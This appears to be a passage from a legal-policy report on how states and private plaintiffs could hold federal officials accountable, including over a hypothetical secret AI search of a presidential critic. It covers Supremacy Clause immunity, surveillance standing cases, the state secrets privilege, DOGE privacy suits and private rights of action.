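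The limits of the immunity are unclear. *Harmonizing Federal Immunities* (2023), an article in the *Virginia Law Review*, found that the Supreme Court had not revisited the doctrine since 1920 and that lower courts generally read it broadly. The best-known exception is *Idaho v. Horiuchi* (2001). A county prosecutor had charged the FBI sniper Lon Horiuchi with manslaughter for killing Vicki Weaver during the 1992 siege at Ruby Ridge, Idaho. A federal appeals court voted six to five to let the case proceed because the judges needed a hearing on the facts to decide whether he had acted reasonably. A newly elected county prosecutor then dropped the charge, and the court withdrew its decision, so it is not binding precedent.

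Protect Democracy's *Why federal officers don't have absolute immunity* lists conduct that federal officers' immunity would probably not cover, including plainly unjustified violence and using evidence they know is false to get a warrant. An official who knowingly gave a judge a fabricated AI finding to get a warrant would fit the last description.

A federal ban on the secret search would help a state prosecutor, because the aides would find it hard to argue that federal law authorised what Congress had forbidden. They could still say they reasonably believed the search was lawful, especially if the Justice Department had approved it in a written opinion. They could also use Morrison's argument that Congress has no power to restrict investigations ordered by the president. If a judge accepted that argument, the ban would be void and the president's order could count as authorisation.

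### The 2020 election cases

The most ambitious state case against a president began in August 2023, when Fani Willis, the district attorney of Fulton County, Georgia, obtained an indictment of Trump and 18 others for an alleged conspiracy to reverse his defeat in the state. Four defendants soon pleaded guilty. Then a defence lawyer revealed that Willis had been in a romantic relationship with the outside lawyer she hired to run the case. A state appeals court disqualified her in December 2024, and Georgia's highest court declined to intervene. Peter Skandalakis, the head of a state body that supports prosecutors, took the case himself after others turned it down. He dropped it on 26 November 2025. He said that no court could realistically try Trump before 2029 and that the alleged conduct was better suited to a federal prosecution.

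Prosecutors in other states fared little better:

- In Michigan a judge dismissed charges against 15 electors in September 2025, because prosecutors had not shown that they intended to deceive anyone.
- In Arizona a judge sent the case back to the grand jury because prosecutors had not shown jurors the federal law on counting electoral votes. The attorney general, Kris Mayes, appealed and lost. ABC News' *Arizona prosecutors dismissing fake elector case but vow to seek new indictment* (2026) reported in June that she was dropping the charges against Meadows, Giuliani and others in order to start again.
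- In Nevada a judge dismissed the case against six electors in August 2026, according to NPR's *Judge drops Nevada case against electors accused of forging certificate* (2026).
- In Wisconsin the charges concern two lawyers and a campaign aide who helped Trump, and a judge allowed the case to move towards trial in December 2025.

These prosecutions failed because of Willis's conduct, errors before a grand jury, weak proof of intent and the time they took. The Georgia indictment came more than two and a half years after the events, which left too little time for a trial before Trump returned to office. Supremacy Clause immunity defeated none of the cases, and most of the defendants had never been federal officials. Trump's only state conviction was unrelated to the 2020 election. A New York jury found him guilty in May 2024 of falsifying business records to hide a payment to an adult-film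 actress, but the judge imposed no punishment because Trump was about to become president again.

The prosecutors in all five elector cases were elected Democrats, and Nevada's attorney general was running for governor when he lost his case. This makes it easy for defendants to complain of partisanship, but it does not show that the charges were unfounded, since the people best placed to charge a president's allies will often be his opponents. Under a Democratic president, a Republican county prosecutor could charge the president's aides on thin evidence. Removal and immunity are the main protections against such charges, which is a reason to keep both even though they slow down sound cases.

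### Minnesota in 2026

Two killings in Minneapolis have tested what a state can do when federal agencies hold the evidence. On 7 January 2026, during an immigration crackdown, an Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officer shot Renee Good as she started to drive away from him. Federal officials said he acted in self-defence. On 24 January, federal officers shot Alex Pretti, a nurse. Both victims were US citizens.

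Local officials asked for a joint investigation after Good's death, as they had in earlier cases, according to ProPublica's *Minnesota Kicks Off Legal Battle With Trump Administration* (2026). Federal officials refused to cooperate. They also kept state investigators away from the scene of Pretti's death, and the state went to court to stop them from destroying or altering evidence.

In March Minnesota sued for access to the evidence, and in July federal officials began to hand over body-camera video and recorded statements, but they soon stopped. In September the US attorney's office told Mary Moriarty, the chief prosecutor of Hennepin County, which includes Minneapolis, that sharing was on hold "in light of challenges with D.C." By late October the federal government still had the phone of the officer who shot Good, the guns that officers fired at Pretti, and several interview recordings,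 according to Associated Press' *Trump administration stopped sharing evidence in Good and Pretti killings* (2026). Nobody had yet been charged over either death.

Minnesota had to sue because state courts generally cannot enforce subpoenas against federal agencies. A state prosecutor must instead request evidence under the agency's own disclosure rules and, if the agency refuses, challenge the refusal in federal court. The Justice Department argues that it may decline such requests and that its rules apply only once formal proceedings are under way. If judges accept that argument, a state could be unable to get the evidence it needs to bring charges until it has already brought them.

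Moriarty has moved faster when she didn't need federal help. In April she charged an ICE officer, Gregory Morgan, with pointing a gun at two people in another car on a highway. Mitchell Hamline School of Law's *Overview of ongoing cases and investigations of individual DHS agent misconduct* quotes her office's explanation that the state police had been able to investigate "without obstruction or interference". Morgan says that the other car swerved at him and that he feared for his safety. Prosecutors call the incident road rage unconnected to his duties. He has moved the case to federal court, and in late November his lawyers were planning to claim Supremacy Clause immunity if the case stayed there.

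In May, Moriarty charged another ICE officer, Christian Castro, with assault and with falsely reporting a crime. Castro had shot a Venezuelan man, Julio Sosa-Celis, through the closed door of a house and then claimed that Sosa-Celis and a friend had attacked him. Video contradicted his account. By the time of the charges, ICE had transferred Castro to Texas, where police arrested him. Governor Tim Walz of Minnesota requested his extradition in June, but Governor Greg Abbott of Texas neither granted nor refused it. Abbott said he was investigating whether Castro was a fugitive, given that ICE had reassigned him.

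Texas law allowed the state to hold Castro for only 90 days. Minnesota sued, but a federal judge ruled that the court could not intervene until Abbott made a decision, and the law sets no deadline for that. Texas released Castro on 27 August. Six days later a federal grand jury indicted him for lying to the FBI, and a court ordered him to appear in Minnesota. State agents arrested him in Minneapolis two days before that hearing, as Nguyen recounts in *Minnesota arrests ICE officer from Texas extradition fight* (2026). Minnesota was able to arrest him only because the Justice Department had brought its own case. A president could pardon Castro for the alleged lies to the FBI, but not for Minnesota's assault charge.

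The Department of Homeland Security, which runs ICE, says states have no authority over federal officers performing their duties. Its top lawyer, James Percival, has called the prosecutions "unconstitutional to the point of being frivolous". The Justice Department has also put pressure on Minnesota, sending grand-jury subpoenas in January to the offices of Walz and other state officials for records on immigration enforcement. A federal judge blocked the subpoenas in June as an attempt to "harass and retaliate", according to Associated Press' *Federal judge halts Trump administration effort to subpoena Walz* (2026).

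Local politics also affects these cases. Whether to charge the officers who killed Good and Pretti became an issue in the election to succeed Moriarty, as Sledge reported in *Decision on Charging Renee Good and Alex Pretti's Killers Looms Over Minneapolis* (2026). A new prosecutor could drop her cases, as happened with the charge against Horiuchi. But delay favors the state if its prosecutors persist. Vladeck points out in *186. When Can States Prosecute Federal Officers?* that most deadlines for federal charges over the immigration crackdown fall in 2030 or later, so the next administration could bring them. Trump could prevent that with a pardon before he leaves office, which would leave only state charges.

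Minnesota had bystanders' videos, bullet holes and a licence plate to start from, but a secret AI search would leave no such public traces. The most promising source of evidence would be the vendor, because a state grand jury can subpoena a private company that does business in the state. The vendor could try to move the dispute to federal court by arguing that it was working for federal officers, and the administration could argue that the records were classified. Before any of that, someone inside the government or the company would have to tell the state about the search.

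## Standing to sue over secret surveillance

A private citizen can sue without a prosecutor's help, and no presidential pardon can end the suit. But federal courts hear only plaintiffs who have standing, and a person under secret government surveillance usually cannot prove standing. The requirement comes from Article III of the Constitution, which limits federal judges to deciding "Cases" and "Controversies". A plaintiff must show a concrete, personal injury that has already happened or is about to happen, and must also show that the defendant caused it and that the court can remedy it.

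Secrecy makes the injury itself hard to prove. When an agency searches someone's emails or tax records, that person notices nothing and the agency holds the only proof, whereas people who live beside a polluted river can test the water.

### Fear of being watched

In 1970 a former intelligence officer revealed that the US Army was keeping files on civilians who took part in lawful protests. Activists sued, arguing that the programme discouraged people from speaking freely. The Supreme Court rejected their suit by five votes to four in *Laird v. Tatum* (1972). The activists had not shown that the army had used the files against them or was about to, and the majority held that fear of what the army might do someday was not an injury.

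*ACLU v. NSA* (2007) concerned President George W. Bush's warrantless wiretapping. The government had admitted that the National Security Agency (NSA) was intercepting some international calls and emails. A district judge in Detroit ruled the programme illegal, but an appeals court threw out the case by two votes to one. The plaintiffs, who included lawyers and journalists, could not show that the NSA had intercepted their own conversations. They could not get the evidence because the government said it was a state secret.

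The leading case is now the Supreme Court's *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013). A 2008 law, usually known as section 702, let the government intercept the communications of foreigners abroad without showing a judge probable cause for each target. Lawyers, journalists and human rights researchers sued on the day it took effect. Their work involved talking to people such as relatives of Guantánamo Bay detainees, and they argued that the government was reasonably likely to intercept those conversations. An appeals court agreed, but the Supreme Court reversed that ruling by five votes to four.

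Justice Alito wrote for the majority that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending". He listed five things that had to happen before the law could harm the plaintiffs. The government had to target their contacts, and to do so under section 702 instead of another legal power. The special court that oversees foreign surveillance had to approve the procedures. The interception had to succeed, and it had to pick up the plaintiffs' own conversations. If the government used another legal power, section 702 would not have caused the injury. Alito acknowledged that the Court had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm, but he thought the plaintiffs had not shown even that.

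Some plaintiffs said they were already paying to avoid surveillance, for example by travelling to meet people in person. Alito replied that nobody can create standing by spending money to avoid a harm that may never come. He also rejected a suggestion that the government could tell a judge privately whether it was listening, because terrorists could then sue and learn from the judge's next ruling whether they were under surveillance.

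Justice Breyer, writing for the four dissenters, thought common sense was enough to predict the interceptions. Under the older law, the government had already intercepted some 10,000 calls and 20,000 emails involving a client of one of the plaintiffs. Within months, leaked documents showed how much the NSA was collecting, which made Breyer's prediction look sound, though they did not show whether the NSA had collected these plaintiffs' conversations.

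### What the Snowden leak changed

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists a large set of classified documents. One was a court order that required a Verizon company to give the NSA daily records of all its customers' calls. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a customer of that company, sued within a week.

In *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015), a federal appeals court in New York held that the ACLU had standing. The government had confirmed that the surveillance order was genuine, so the judges did not have to guess whether the government had the ACLU's records. The ACLU did not have to show that any official had looked at them, because the collection itself was the injury. The court also ruled that Congress had never authorised the programme, and Congress ended it by statute a few weeks later.

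The leak helped only the people it covered. In *Obama v. Klayman* (2015), an appeals court in Washington lifted an order that other plaintiffs had won against the same programme, because they were customers of Verizon Wireless and the leaked document concerned a different Verizon company.

### The state secrets privilege

Even a plaintiff with good evidence can lose because of the state secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence in court when disclosure would endanger national security. The modern rule comes from *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), in which the widows of three civilians killed in a military plane crash asked for the accident report. The head of the department that controls the information must personally consider the matter before claiming the privilege. If the judge accepts the claim, neither side can use the evidence, and the judge will dismiss the case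 if it cannot continue without it. The Supreme Court upheld the claim in *Reynolds* without reading the report. The report, which became public decades later, described a badly maintained aircraft and contained little that looked like a military secret.

The state secrets privilege ended *Wikimedia v. NSA*. The foundation that runs Wikipedia sued in 2015 over "Upstream" surveillance, in which the NSA searches traffic as it crosses the internet's main cables. Wikimedia argued that it had so much traffic, spread so widely, that the NSA must have copied some of it. In 2021 an appeals court found the evidence for this strong enough to justify a trial, but dismissed the suit because the government could not defend itself without revealing how Upstream worked.

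In *Jewel v. NSA*, filed in 2008, AT&T customers relied on testimony from Mark Klein, a retired technician who described a secure room in San Francisco where the company sent copies of internet traffic. The judge read the government's classified evidence in private. He dismissed the case in 2019, partly because he concluded that even ruling on whether the plaintiffs had standing would endanger national security. An appeals court upheld the dismissal because the plaintiffs' public evidence did not prove that the NSA had collected their data. The Supreme Court declined to hear either case.

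The Supreme Court has unanimously held that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) does not displace the state secrets privilege, as the Congressional Research Service's *FBI v. Fazaga* (2022) explains. FISA lets a judge examine sensitive material behind closed doors to decide whether surveillance was legal. Three Muslim men in California, who said the FBI had sent an informant to spy on their mosques, argued that this procedure replaced the privilege, and an appeals court agreed. The Supreme Court reversed because FISA does not mention the privilege, and the justices would not treat that omission as a decision by Congress to displace it.

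In *Fazaga*, the Court did not decide whether the closed-door procedure applies when the target of surveillance is the one suing, whether the FBI's evidence was privileged, or whether the trial judge was right to dismiss the claims. It also did not decide whether the privilege comes only from judge-made law, which Congress can change, or partly from the Constitution. A law on government AI could expressly replace the privilege with private review by a judge, but the government would argue that Congress has no power to do that.

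### Injuries that Congress creates

Congress might also try to solve the problem by declaring that anyone whose data the government unlawfully feeds into an AI system has suffered an injury. *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) limits this approach. TransUnion, a credit bureau, had wrongly marked thousands of people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. A federal statute gave them the right to sue. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that only the 1,853 people whose reports TransUnion had sent to businesses had standing to sue over the false alerts. The other 6,332 had false alerts in files that nobody outside the company had seen.

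Justice Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that a breach of a statute is not in itself an injury. The harm must closely resemble one that American courts have traditionally recognised, but need not match it exactly. He compared the false alerts to defamation, which requires that the false statement reach someone other than the person it is about.

This distinction matters for an AI system that searches for suspects. If the system wrongly marks a citizen as a likely criminal but no one acts on the file, he is in much the same position as the 6,332. He has a better case if he complains that officials went through his private records, because courts have long treated prying as a wrong even when the intruder tells nobody what he found.

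### The DOGE suits

Recent lawsuits have tested that theory. In January 2025 President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), with a mandate to modernise government technology. Its staff soon had access to databases holding Social Security, Treasury and federal personnel records. Unions and other groups sued, many of them under the Privacy Act of 1974, which restricts who may see personal records inside the government. Unlike the plaintiffs in *Clapper*, they could show that DOGE had access to their members' data. The parties disagreed about whether access alone was an injury, without proof of misuse.

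The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland, Virginia and three nearby states, was sceptical at first. In April 2025 a panel sided with the administration in a case over data at several agencies, including the Treasury. Fortune (2025) quoted Judge Agee's objection to treating "abstract access to personal information" as a concrete injury. That month Judge Ellen Hollander in Maryland barred DOGE from seeing identifiable personal records at the Social Security Administration. The Supreme Court suspended her order in June 2025, with three justices dissenting, and did not discuss standing.

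All fifteen judges of the Fourth Circuit then reviewed Hollander's order. In *American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees v. Social Security Administration*, Heytens, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) split nine to six on two questions, with a different majority on each. Nine judges held that unauthorised access is an injury. Judge Heytens compared it to "intrusion upon seclusion", a traditional privacy wrong that covers opening someone's mail or examining his bank account. He gave the example of a psychiatrist who hands a patient's private journal to the office janitor. The patient is injured even if the janitor tells no one, and even though the psychiatrist was allowed to read the journal.

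Judge Richardson, writing for the other six, thought the harm in such cases comes from knowing that someone is snooping on you in particular. DOGE had general access to a large database and was not investigating the plaintiffs. Heytens answered that entering someone's home without permission is a trespass even when the owner is away.

The plaintiffs nevertheless lost their injunction. Heytens and two colleagues joined the six to cancel it, reasoning that the harm was not irreparable because a court could later award damages or order DOGE to destroy the data. By then the government had admitted that DOGE had used an unauthorised outside server to share Social Security data, and that DOGE staff may have agreed to give data to a political group that wanted to overturn election results in some states. The appeals judges did not consider this, because Hollander had not known of it when she made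 her order. She has since let the plaintiffs gather evidence on whether DOGE disobeyed her, according to Law360's *Gov't Arg. For DOGE Access Stay Is 'Red Herring,' Judge Says*.

Several trial judges elsewhere have also found standing, with mixed results for the plaintiffs:

- In New York, Judge Denise Cote held in June 2025 that the violation lay in the intrusion and not in any misuse of the data, according to Privacy Daily's *District Judge Rules DOGE Lacks Need for Access to OPM Data* (2025). In October 2026 she ruled that the Office of Personnel Management had broken the Privacy Act, as Trujillo (2026), in *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful*, reported. The agency had already withdrawn the access, and Cote has yet to decide on a remedy.
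- In Washington, Judge Christopher Cooper let federal employees go ahead with a claim in March 2026. Mealey's' *Class Action DOGE Data Privacy Suit Survives Dismissal Motion* (2026) notes that he accepted the cost of identity-theft protection as damages under the Privacy Act.
- Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, also in Washington, ruled against two unions and an advocacy group over Treasury payment data that same week. They had standing, but they had not shown a "final agency action", which the Administrative Procedure Act requires, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Defeats Unions’ Bid to Deny Access to Treasury Payment Data* (2026).

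The Fourth Circuit's decision binds federal trial courts in only five states. The Supreme Court could still adopt Richardson's view, and the close vote in *TransUnion* gives plaintiffs little reason for confidence.

A related suit challenges the merging of government data. In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security connected its immigration database to Social Security records so officials could check the citizenship of many people at once. A judge refused to block the system in November 2025 but ruled for the challengers in June 2026. In *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026), the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to deny the government's request to suspend that ruling during its appeal. The challengers could sue within months because the department had announced what it was doing.

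### What the critic could prove

The president's critic in the secret AI search starts in a worse position than any of these plaintiffs. Before anyone charges him, he knows nothing about the search. Even if he suspects one, he would have to guess that the system exists, that it holds his records and that the aides searched for him. Under *Clapper*, he cannot base a case on such guesses or make the government tell a judge whether they are right.

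Once prosecutors charge him with mortgage fraud, he no longer has to establish standing, because a defendant can always contest the case against him. But he will struggle to find out what led to the charge. The government must notify a defendant if it plans to use evidence derived from section 702 surveillance, and Alito cited that duty in *Clapper* as proof that courts could still review the law. Yet prosecutors did not start telling defendants when evidence came indirectly from such surveillance until October 2013, after the Snowden leak. No similar duty covers an AI search of mortgage files and other records that agencies already hold.

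The critic would need the government's files to show that it singled him out for his politics. *United States v. Armstrong* (1996) lets a defendant demand them only after he produces some evidence that prosecutors spared similar people. The best evidence would be the system's own list of offences by the president's allies, which is in the files he is asking for. Critics whom the system searched without finding a crime would never face charges, so they would not have even this chance to get the files.

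A leak would help him most if it included his name. He could then satisfy both sides of the Fourth Circuit's argument, because officials had searched his records without authority and he would know they had targeted him. A leak that revealed the system but not its targets would be less useful. If the system had copied everyone's records, any citizen might sue, as the ACLU did over the Verizon order, but if it had searched for only fifty people, each would need the list of targets to sue. A narrow search aimed at political enemies is therefore harder to challenge than mass collection, although it is probably more dangerous.

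The administration could still refuse to confirm that a leaked document was real. In *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022), the Supreme Court let the government withhold information that would confirm whether the CIA had run a prison in Poland, even though journalists and a European court had already said it had. The administration would find it hard to claim the state secrets privilege over mortgage applications and tax returns. The claim would be easier if the system also held intelligence reports, so the aides have a reason to add them.

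### Should the rules be so strict?

The main defence of strict standing rules is the separation of powers. If anyone could sue over any breach of the law, unelected judges would supervise the whole executive branch, and political opponents could take every policy dispute to court. In *Laird* Chief Justice Burger warned against making judges "virtually continuing monitors" of executive action, a job he thought belonged to Congress, through its committees and its control of spending. In *Clapper* the Court added that judges should be especially careful when asked to strike down an act of another branch, and noted that courts had often turned away challenges to intelligence programmes. Kavanaugh wrote in *TransUnion* that enforcing the law on behalf of the public is the executive's job, and that Congress cannot hand it to people who have suffered no harm.

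Critics reply that this leaves some violations with no one who can challenge them. The plaintiffs in *Clapper* made this argument, and the Supreme Court answered with an older precedent that the absence of any other possible plaintiff is no reason to find standing. But the majority thought section 702 was still open to challenge, because a special court reviewed the surveillance procedures, defendants were supposed to get notice, and communications companies could contest the government's orders. None of these safeguards would apply to the secret AI search, because no judge approved it, no statute requires notice, and the vendor is a willing partner.

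The defence is persuasive when the public knows about a programme and can vote against the people responsible. It is much weaker when officials hide the programme, because Congress and the voters cannot respond to something they do not know about. It is weaker still when Congress has banned the conduct by statute, since a judge who enforces the ban is carrying out the elected branches' decision. Kavanaugh's argument is also weak when the executive broke the law, because it leaves enforcement to the lawbreakers. But the Supreme Court has made no exception for these cases, so a plaintiff would still have to prove that the search affected him.

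## Laws that let private parties sue

If a leak names a critic of the president as the target of a secret search, a judge may accept that the search injured him. The critic still needs a private right of action to sue, and many federal statutes do not provide one.

### How Congress creates a right to sue

Federal courts used to infer private rights to sue when statutes did not mention them. In *J.I. Case v. Borak* (1964), the Supreme Court let a shareholder sue over a misleading company document because private suits would help achieve what Congress wanted from the securities statute. The Court was stricter in *Cort v. Ash* (1975). A Bethlehem Steel shareholder had sued the company's chairman and directors over political advertisements, relying on a criminal ban on corporate spending in federal elections. The justices unanimously refused to infer a right to sue from little more than a criminal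 prohibition.

The rule today comes from the Supreme Court's *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001). Alabama gave its driving test only in English, and Martha Sandoval, a Mexican immigrant, argued that this broke federal rules against practices that disadvantage ethnic minorities, even unintentionally. The Congressional Research Service's *Private Actions to Sue for Civil Rights Violations in Federally Assisted Programs* explains that the Court held, 5–4, that Congress had not given individuals a right to sue over such unintentional discrimination. Justice Scalia wrote that judges must look for Congress's intent, starting with the statute's text. A plaintiff needs positive evidence that Congress wanted private suits, so a statute's silence on the question counts against the plaintiff.

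Scalia added that a statute focused on the people it regulates, rather than those it protects, implies no right to sue. A law that begins "No federal official may use AI to..." has this form. An agency cannot fill the gap with a regulation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Excerpts From Court's Ruling*. Congress has to create the right itself, and it often does. *Private Enforcement at the Founding and Article II* counts more than 350 such rights in federal law.

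Congress must also waive sovereign immunity before plaintiffs can sue the government, and courts read any ambiguity in a waiver in the government's favour. *FAA v. Cooper* (2012) arose from a search similar to the one in the AI scenario. Investigators compared the names of some 45,000 pilots with Social Security's disability records and found Stanmore Cooper, who had hidden his HIV infection from the aviation authorities. He pleaded guilty to a minor offence, then sued because the agencies had unlawfully shared his records. The Privacy Act makes the government liable for "actual damages", and Cooper claimed for humiliation and distress. The Supreme Court held 5–3 that he could not recover for these harms because "actual damages" could mean financial loss alone.

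### Suing without a private right of action

The main fallback is the Administrative Procedure Act, which offers court orders but no damages. The ACLU won its 2015 ruling against the bulk collection of call records under the Act. But the challenged action must be "final", meaning the agency has finished deciding and legal consequences follow. An agency that quietly runs a search may never take a final action. The Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the president is not an "agency" under the Act, and courts generally treat his closest advisers the same way. If White House aides ran the search themselves, the critic would have to challenge the agencies that gave them the data.

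Courts also have an older power, inherited from English equity, to stop officials from exceeding their legal authority. In *American School of Magnetic Healing v. McAnnulty* (1902), a postmaster had stopped delivering mail to a Missouri business that claimed the mind could cure disease. The Supreme Court held that he had no statutory power to do so and that a court could intervene. In 1952 steel companies sued President Truman's commerce secretary and won back the mills the government had seized.

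This power has narrowed. *Armstrong v. Exceptional Child Center* (2015) held that Congress can displace it, even by implication. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Court called a claim that an agency exceeded its powers a "Hail Mary pass", meaning that it rarely succeeds. The agency must have done something a statute specifically forbids, and the plaintiff must have no other adequate way to obtain review. A precise ban on AI searches would help the critic meet the first condition, even if Congress refused to add a private right of action. The government would probably reply that Congress left enforcement to prosecutors when it chose criminal penalties.

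### What the surveillance and privacy statutes offer

Several existing laws let people claim money for surveillance or the misuse of personal records. They differ in who can be sued.

| Law | Main wrong covered | Possible defendant | Minimum damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| FISA, section 1810 | Unlawful electronic surveillance, or use of its results | Individuals and companies, but not the United States | $1,000, or $100 a day if greater |
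| Wiretap Act | Intercepting communications | Individuals and companies, but not the United States | Usually $10,000, or $100 a day if greater |
| Stored Communications Act | Unlawful access to stored messages, or disclosure of messages and customer records | Individuals and companies, but not the United States | $1,000 |
| Section 2712, added by the 2001 PATRIOT Act | Willful breaches of the wiretap and stored-communications laws, and misuse of information gathered under FISA | The United States | $10,000 |
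| Privacy Act | Mishandling of personal records by agencies | The agency | $1,000, if the plaintiff proves a financial loss |

The communications laws would not help the critic if the AI system only analysed tax returns, mortgage applications and other records that agencies already held. The Privacy Act covers such records, but he could win damages only for an intentional or willful breach. Agencies can also exempt criminal-investigation files from much of the Act, and the D.C. Circuit has held that the Act does not cover the offices of the president and vice-president. Under the Act, a court can order an agency to release or correct a record but not to stop sharing one, so plaintiffs in the DOGE cases relied on the Administrative Procedure Act for their injunctions.

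### *Al-Haramain v. Obama*

Two American lawyers, Wendell Belew and Asim Ghafoor, won damages for President Bush's warrantless wiretapping but lost them on appeal. They represented the Al-Haramain Islamic Foundation, a charity in Oregon that the Treasury was investigating for links to terrorism. In 2004, during proceedings to freeze the charity's assets, officials accidentally gave it a top-secret document. The charity and the two lawyers came to believe that the government had listened to their calls, and they sued in 2006.

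The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled in 2007 that the document was a state secret, and without it the charity could not prove standing. The court sent the case back to the trial court to decide whether FISA displaced the state secrets privilege. Judge Vaughn Walker decided that it did, but told the plaintiffs to use public sources to show that they had been targets. By then the FBI had admitted using surveillance in its investigation of the charity, and the Treasury had acknowledged intercepting calls that involved one of its members.

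In 2010 Walker held the government liable under section 1810. He awarded each lawyer $20,400, at $100 a day, and gave the plaintiffs' legal team more than $2.5 million in fees. The charity received nothing because he found that it fell within FISA's broad definition of a foreign power or its agent, and neither can claim damages under that section.

The Ninth Circuit cancelled the awards in *Al-Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Obama* (2012). Walker had reasoned that a right to damages would be worth little unless plaintiffs could sue the government, so Congress must have waived immunity by implication. Judge McKeown answered that a waiver has to be explicit. Section 1810 allows suits against any "person", and FISA's definition of a person includes federal employees but not the United States. Congress had shown that it knew how to write a waiver in 2001, when it let people sue the government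 for misusing information gathered under FISA. An early draft of that waiver would also have covered unlawful surveillance under section 1810, but Congress deleted that part the next day.

The government could therefore owe damages for misusing intercepted calls but not for intercepting them. McKeown conceded that this might seem "anomalous and even unfair" but thought only Congress could change it. Stanford CIS (2012), a law and technology centre, called it a travesty of justice.

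The plaintiffs had also sued the FBI's director, Robert Mueller, personally. They alleged little except that the FBI had used the programme's results and that Mueller had threatened to resign over its legality. The appeals court agreed with Walker that this claim should fail. EFF, a digital rights group, pointed out that section 1810 now allowed claims only against officials personally, not against the government. A similar case might not get as far today, because the Supreme Court has since rejected Walker's view that FISA displaces the state secrets privilege.

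A law on government AI could repeat this mistake if it let victims sue "any person" but left out the United States. If it covered only the disclosure of AI findings, victims might also have no remedy for the search itself.

### Suing the vendor

A private company has no sovereign immunity of its own. In January 2006 EFF sued AT&T in *Hepting v. AT&T* on behalf of customers whose communications the company had allegedly passed to the NSA. The case relied on Mark Klein, the retired technician whose testimony was later used in *Jewel*. AT&T and the government asked Judge Walker to dismiss the case. He refused, because officials had already disclosed the broad outline of the surveillance and because no reasonable company could have believed that the alleged dragnet was legal. He was soon hearing dozens of similar suits against telephone companies.

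Congress stopped these suits in July 2008. Under the FISA Amendments Act, a judge had to dismiss a case if the attorney general certified either that the company had not given the alleged help, or that it had helped with a counterterrorism programme that the president authorised between September 2001 and January 2007 and had received written assurance that the programme was lawful. The judge could reject a certification that lacked substantial evidence, but might have to keep the reasons for accepting one secret. Walker dismissed the cases in 2009, the Ninth Circuit upheld the statute in 2011, and the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal.

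Supporters of the immunity argued that the companies had trusted official assurances in an emergency and would hesitate to help in the next one if lawsuits ruined them. A company cannot easily check a legal opinion it is not allowed to read. But the wiretap laws already protected companies that relied in good faith on a court order or a proper government certification. The 2008 Act extended protection beyond these cases, which weakened companies' reason to insist on an order or certification.

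The danger is greater when an AI vendor helps a president's aides, because the attorney general who certifies the work may be part of the scheme. A statute could allow only two defences: a court order or Congress's approval of the particular system. It could also expressly deny vendors any share in the government's immunity. In *Campbell-Ewald v. Gomez* (2016), the Supreme Court denied immunity to a Navy contractor that had allegedly broken both federal law and the government's instructions, but a vendor that followed the government's instructions would have a stronger argument for immunity.

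### What research shows about private suits

Private plaintiffs already bring most of the lawsuits that enforce federal statutes. Farhang (2011), in *Litigation and Reform*, counted more than 1.6 million such suits over the previous decade, about 97% of them brought by private parties. The annual rate rose from 3 per 100,000 people in 1967 to 29 in 1996.

Farhang, a political scientist, traces much of this growth to distrust between Congress and the president. From the late 1960s, Democrats often controlled Congress while Republicans ran the agencies, and private suits let Congress bypass officials it expected to enforce the law laxly. *Public Regulation and Private Lawsuits in the American Separation of Powers System* (Farhang 2008) tested this idea on legislation from 1887 to 2004 and found that conflict between the branches was a powerful cause of the incentives for private suits that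 Congress wrote into law.

A Congress that fears a president's use of AI would have the same motive to let private parties sue, though it would need his signature or enough votes to override a veto. The motive is weaker when his own party controls Congress, even though the danger may be greater. But support need not split by party. *A New (Republican) Litigation State?* (Burbank and Farhang 2021) found that by 2015–18 the two parties gave roughly equal support to bills that let private parties sue and recover legal fees if they won.

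How many people use such a right depends partly on whether a suit pays. Farhang (2007), in *Congressional Mobilization of Private Litigants*, gives the example of a person who has lost $1,000, has a 50% chance of winning and faces $1,000 in costs. The expected award is $500, so suing loses $500 on average. If Congress triples the damages, suing gains $500 on average. Adding a rule of proof that raises the chance of winning to 80% increases the gain to $1,400, and also making a losing defendant pay the plaintiff's costs increases it to $2,200.

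Farhang tested this reasoning on a 1991 law that let victims of intentional job discrimination claim much larger damages. Victims must complain to the federal employment commission before suing, and he analysed complaints filed from 1980 to 2002. After he controlled for unemployment, press coverage and other factors, the law was associated with a 58% rise in complaints. Complaints of age discrimination, which the new damages did not cover, showed no such change, so a general surge in workplace complaints probably does not explain the rise.

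The evidence that fee awards increase lawsuits is weaker. A 1988 study by Theodore Eisenberg and Stewart Schwab found "scant evidence" that a 1976 law awarding fees to successful civil rights plaintiffs had increased suits against state officials. Farhang suggests that people may know more about damages than about fee rules, or that the 1976 change was smaller. Fee awards still matter when the harm is hard to value in money. In *Al-Haramain*, the fees were about 60 times the two lawyers' damages, and few people could afford to bring such a suit if they had to pay the fees themselves.

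These findings probably overstate how far damages would deter a government, because taxpayers usually cover judgments against the United States, whereas a company pays from its own money. To counter this, Section 2712 requires the agency to repay the award from its own budget and consider whether to discipline the employees involved. An AI statute could include both rules.

### Abuse, gaps and repeal

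*Private Enforcement of Statutory and Administrative Law in the United States* (Burbank, Farhang and Kritzer, 2011) reviews the objections to private suits. Critics say that plaintiffs bring weak cases to extract settlements, that judges lack expertise, and that private suits override an agency's decision not to enforce. Some also argue that private suits intrude on the president's constitutional power to execute the law. The objection about overriding agencies has little force when the agencies serve the lawbreaker.

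Weak cases are a more serious worry, because a ban on political misuse of AI would tempt activists to sue every administration they opposed. Standing rules would stop many of these suits, and courts can make plaintiffs who bring frivolous claims pay the other side's fees. Congress would also need to cap total damages. At $1,000 a person, an unlawful search of 100 million people's records would lead to $100 billion in damages, and judges might strain to avoid awarding that much. Congress capped class-action awards under the Truth in Lending Act, a consumer credit law, for much the same reason.

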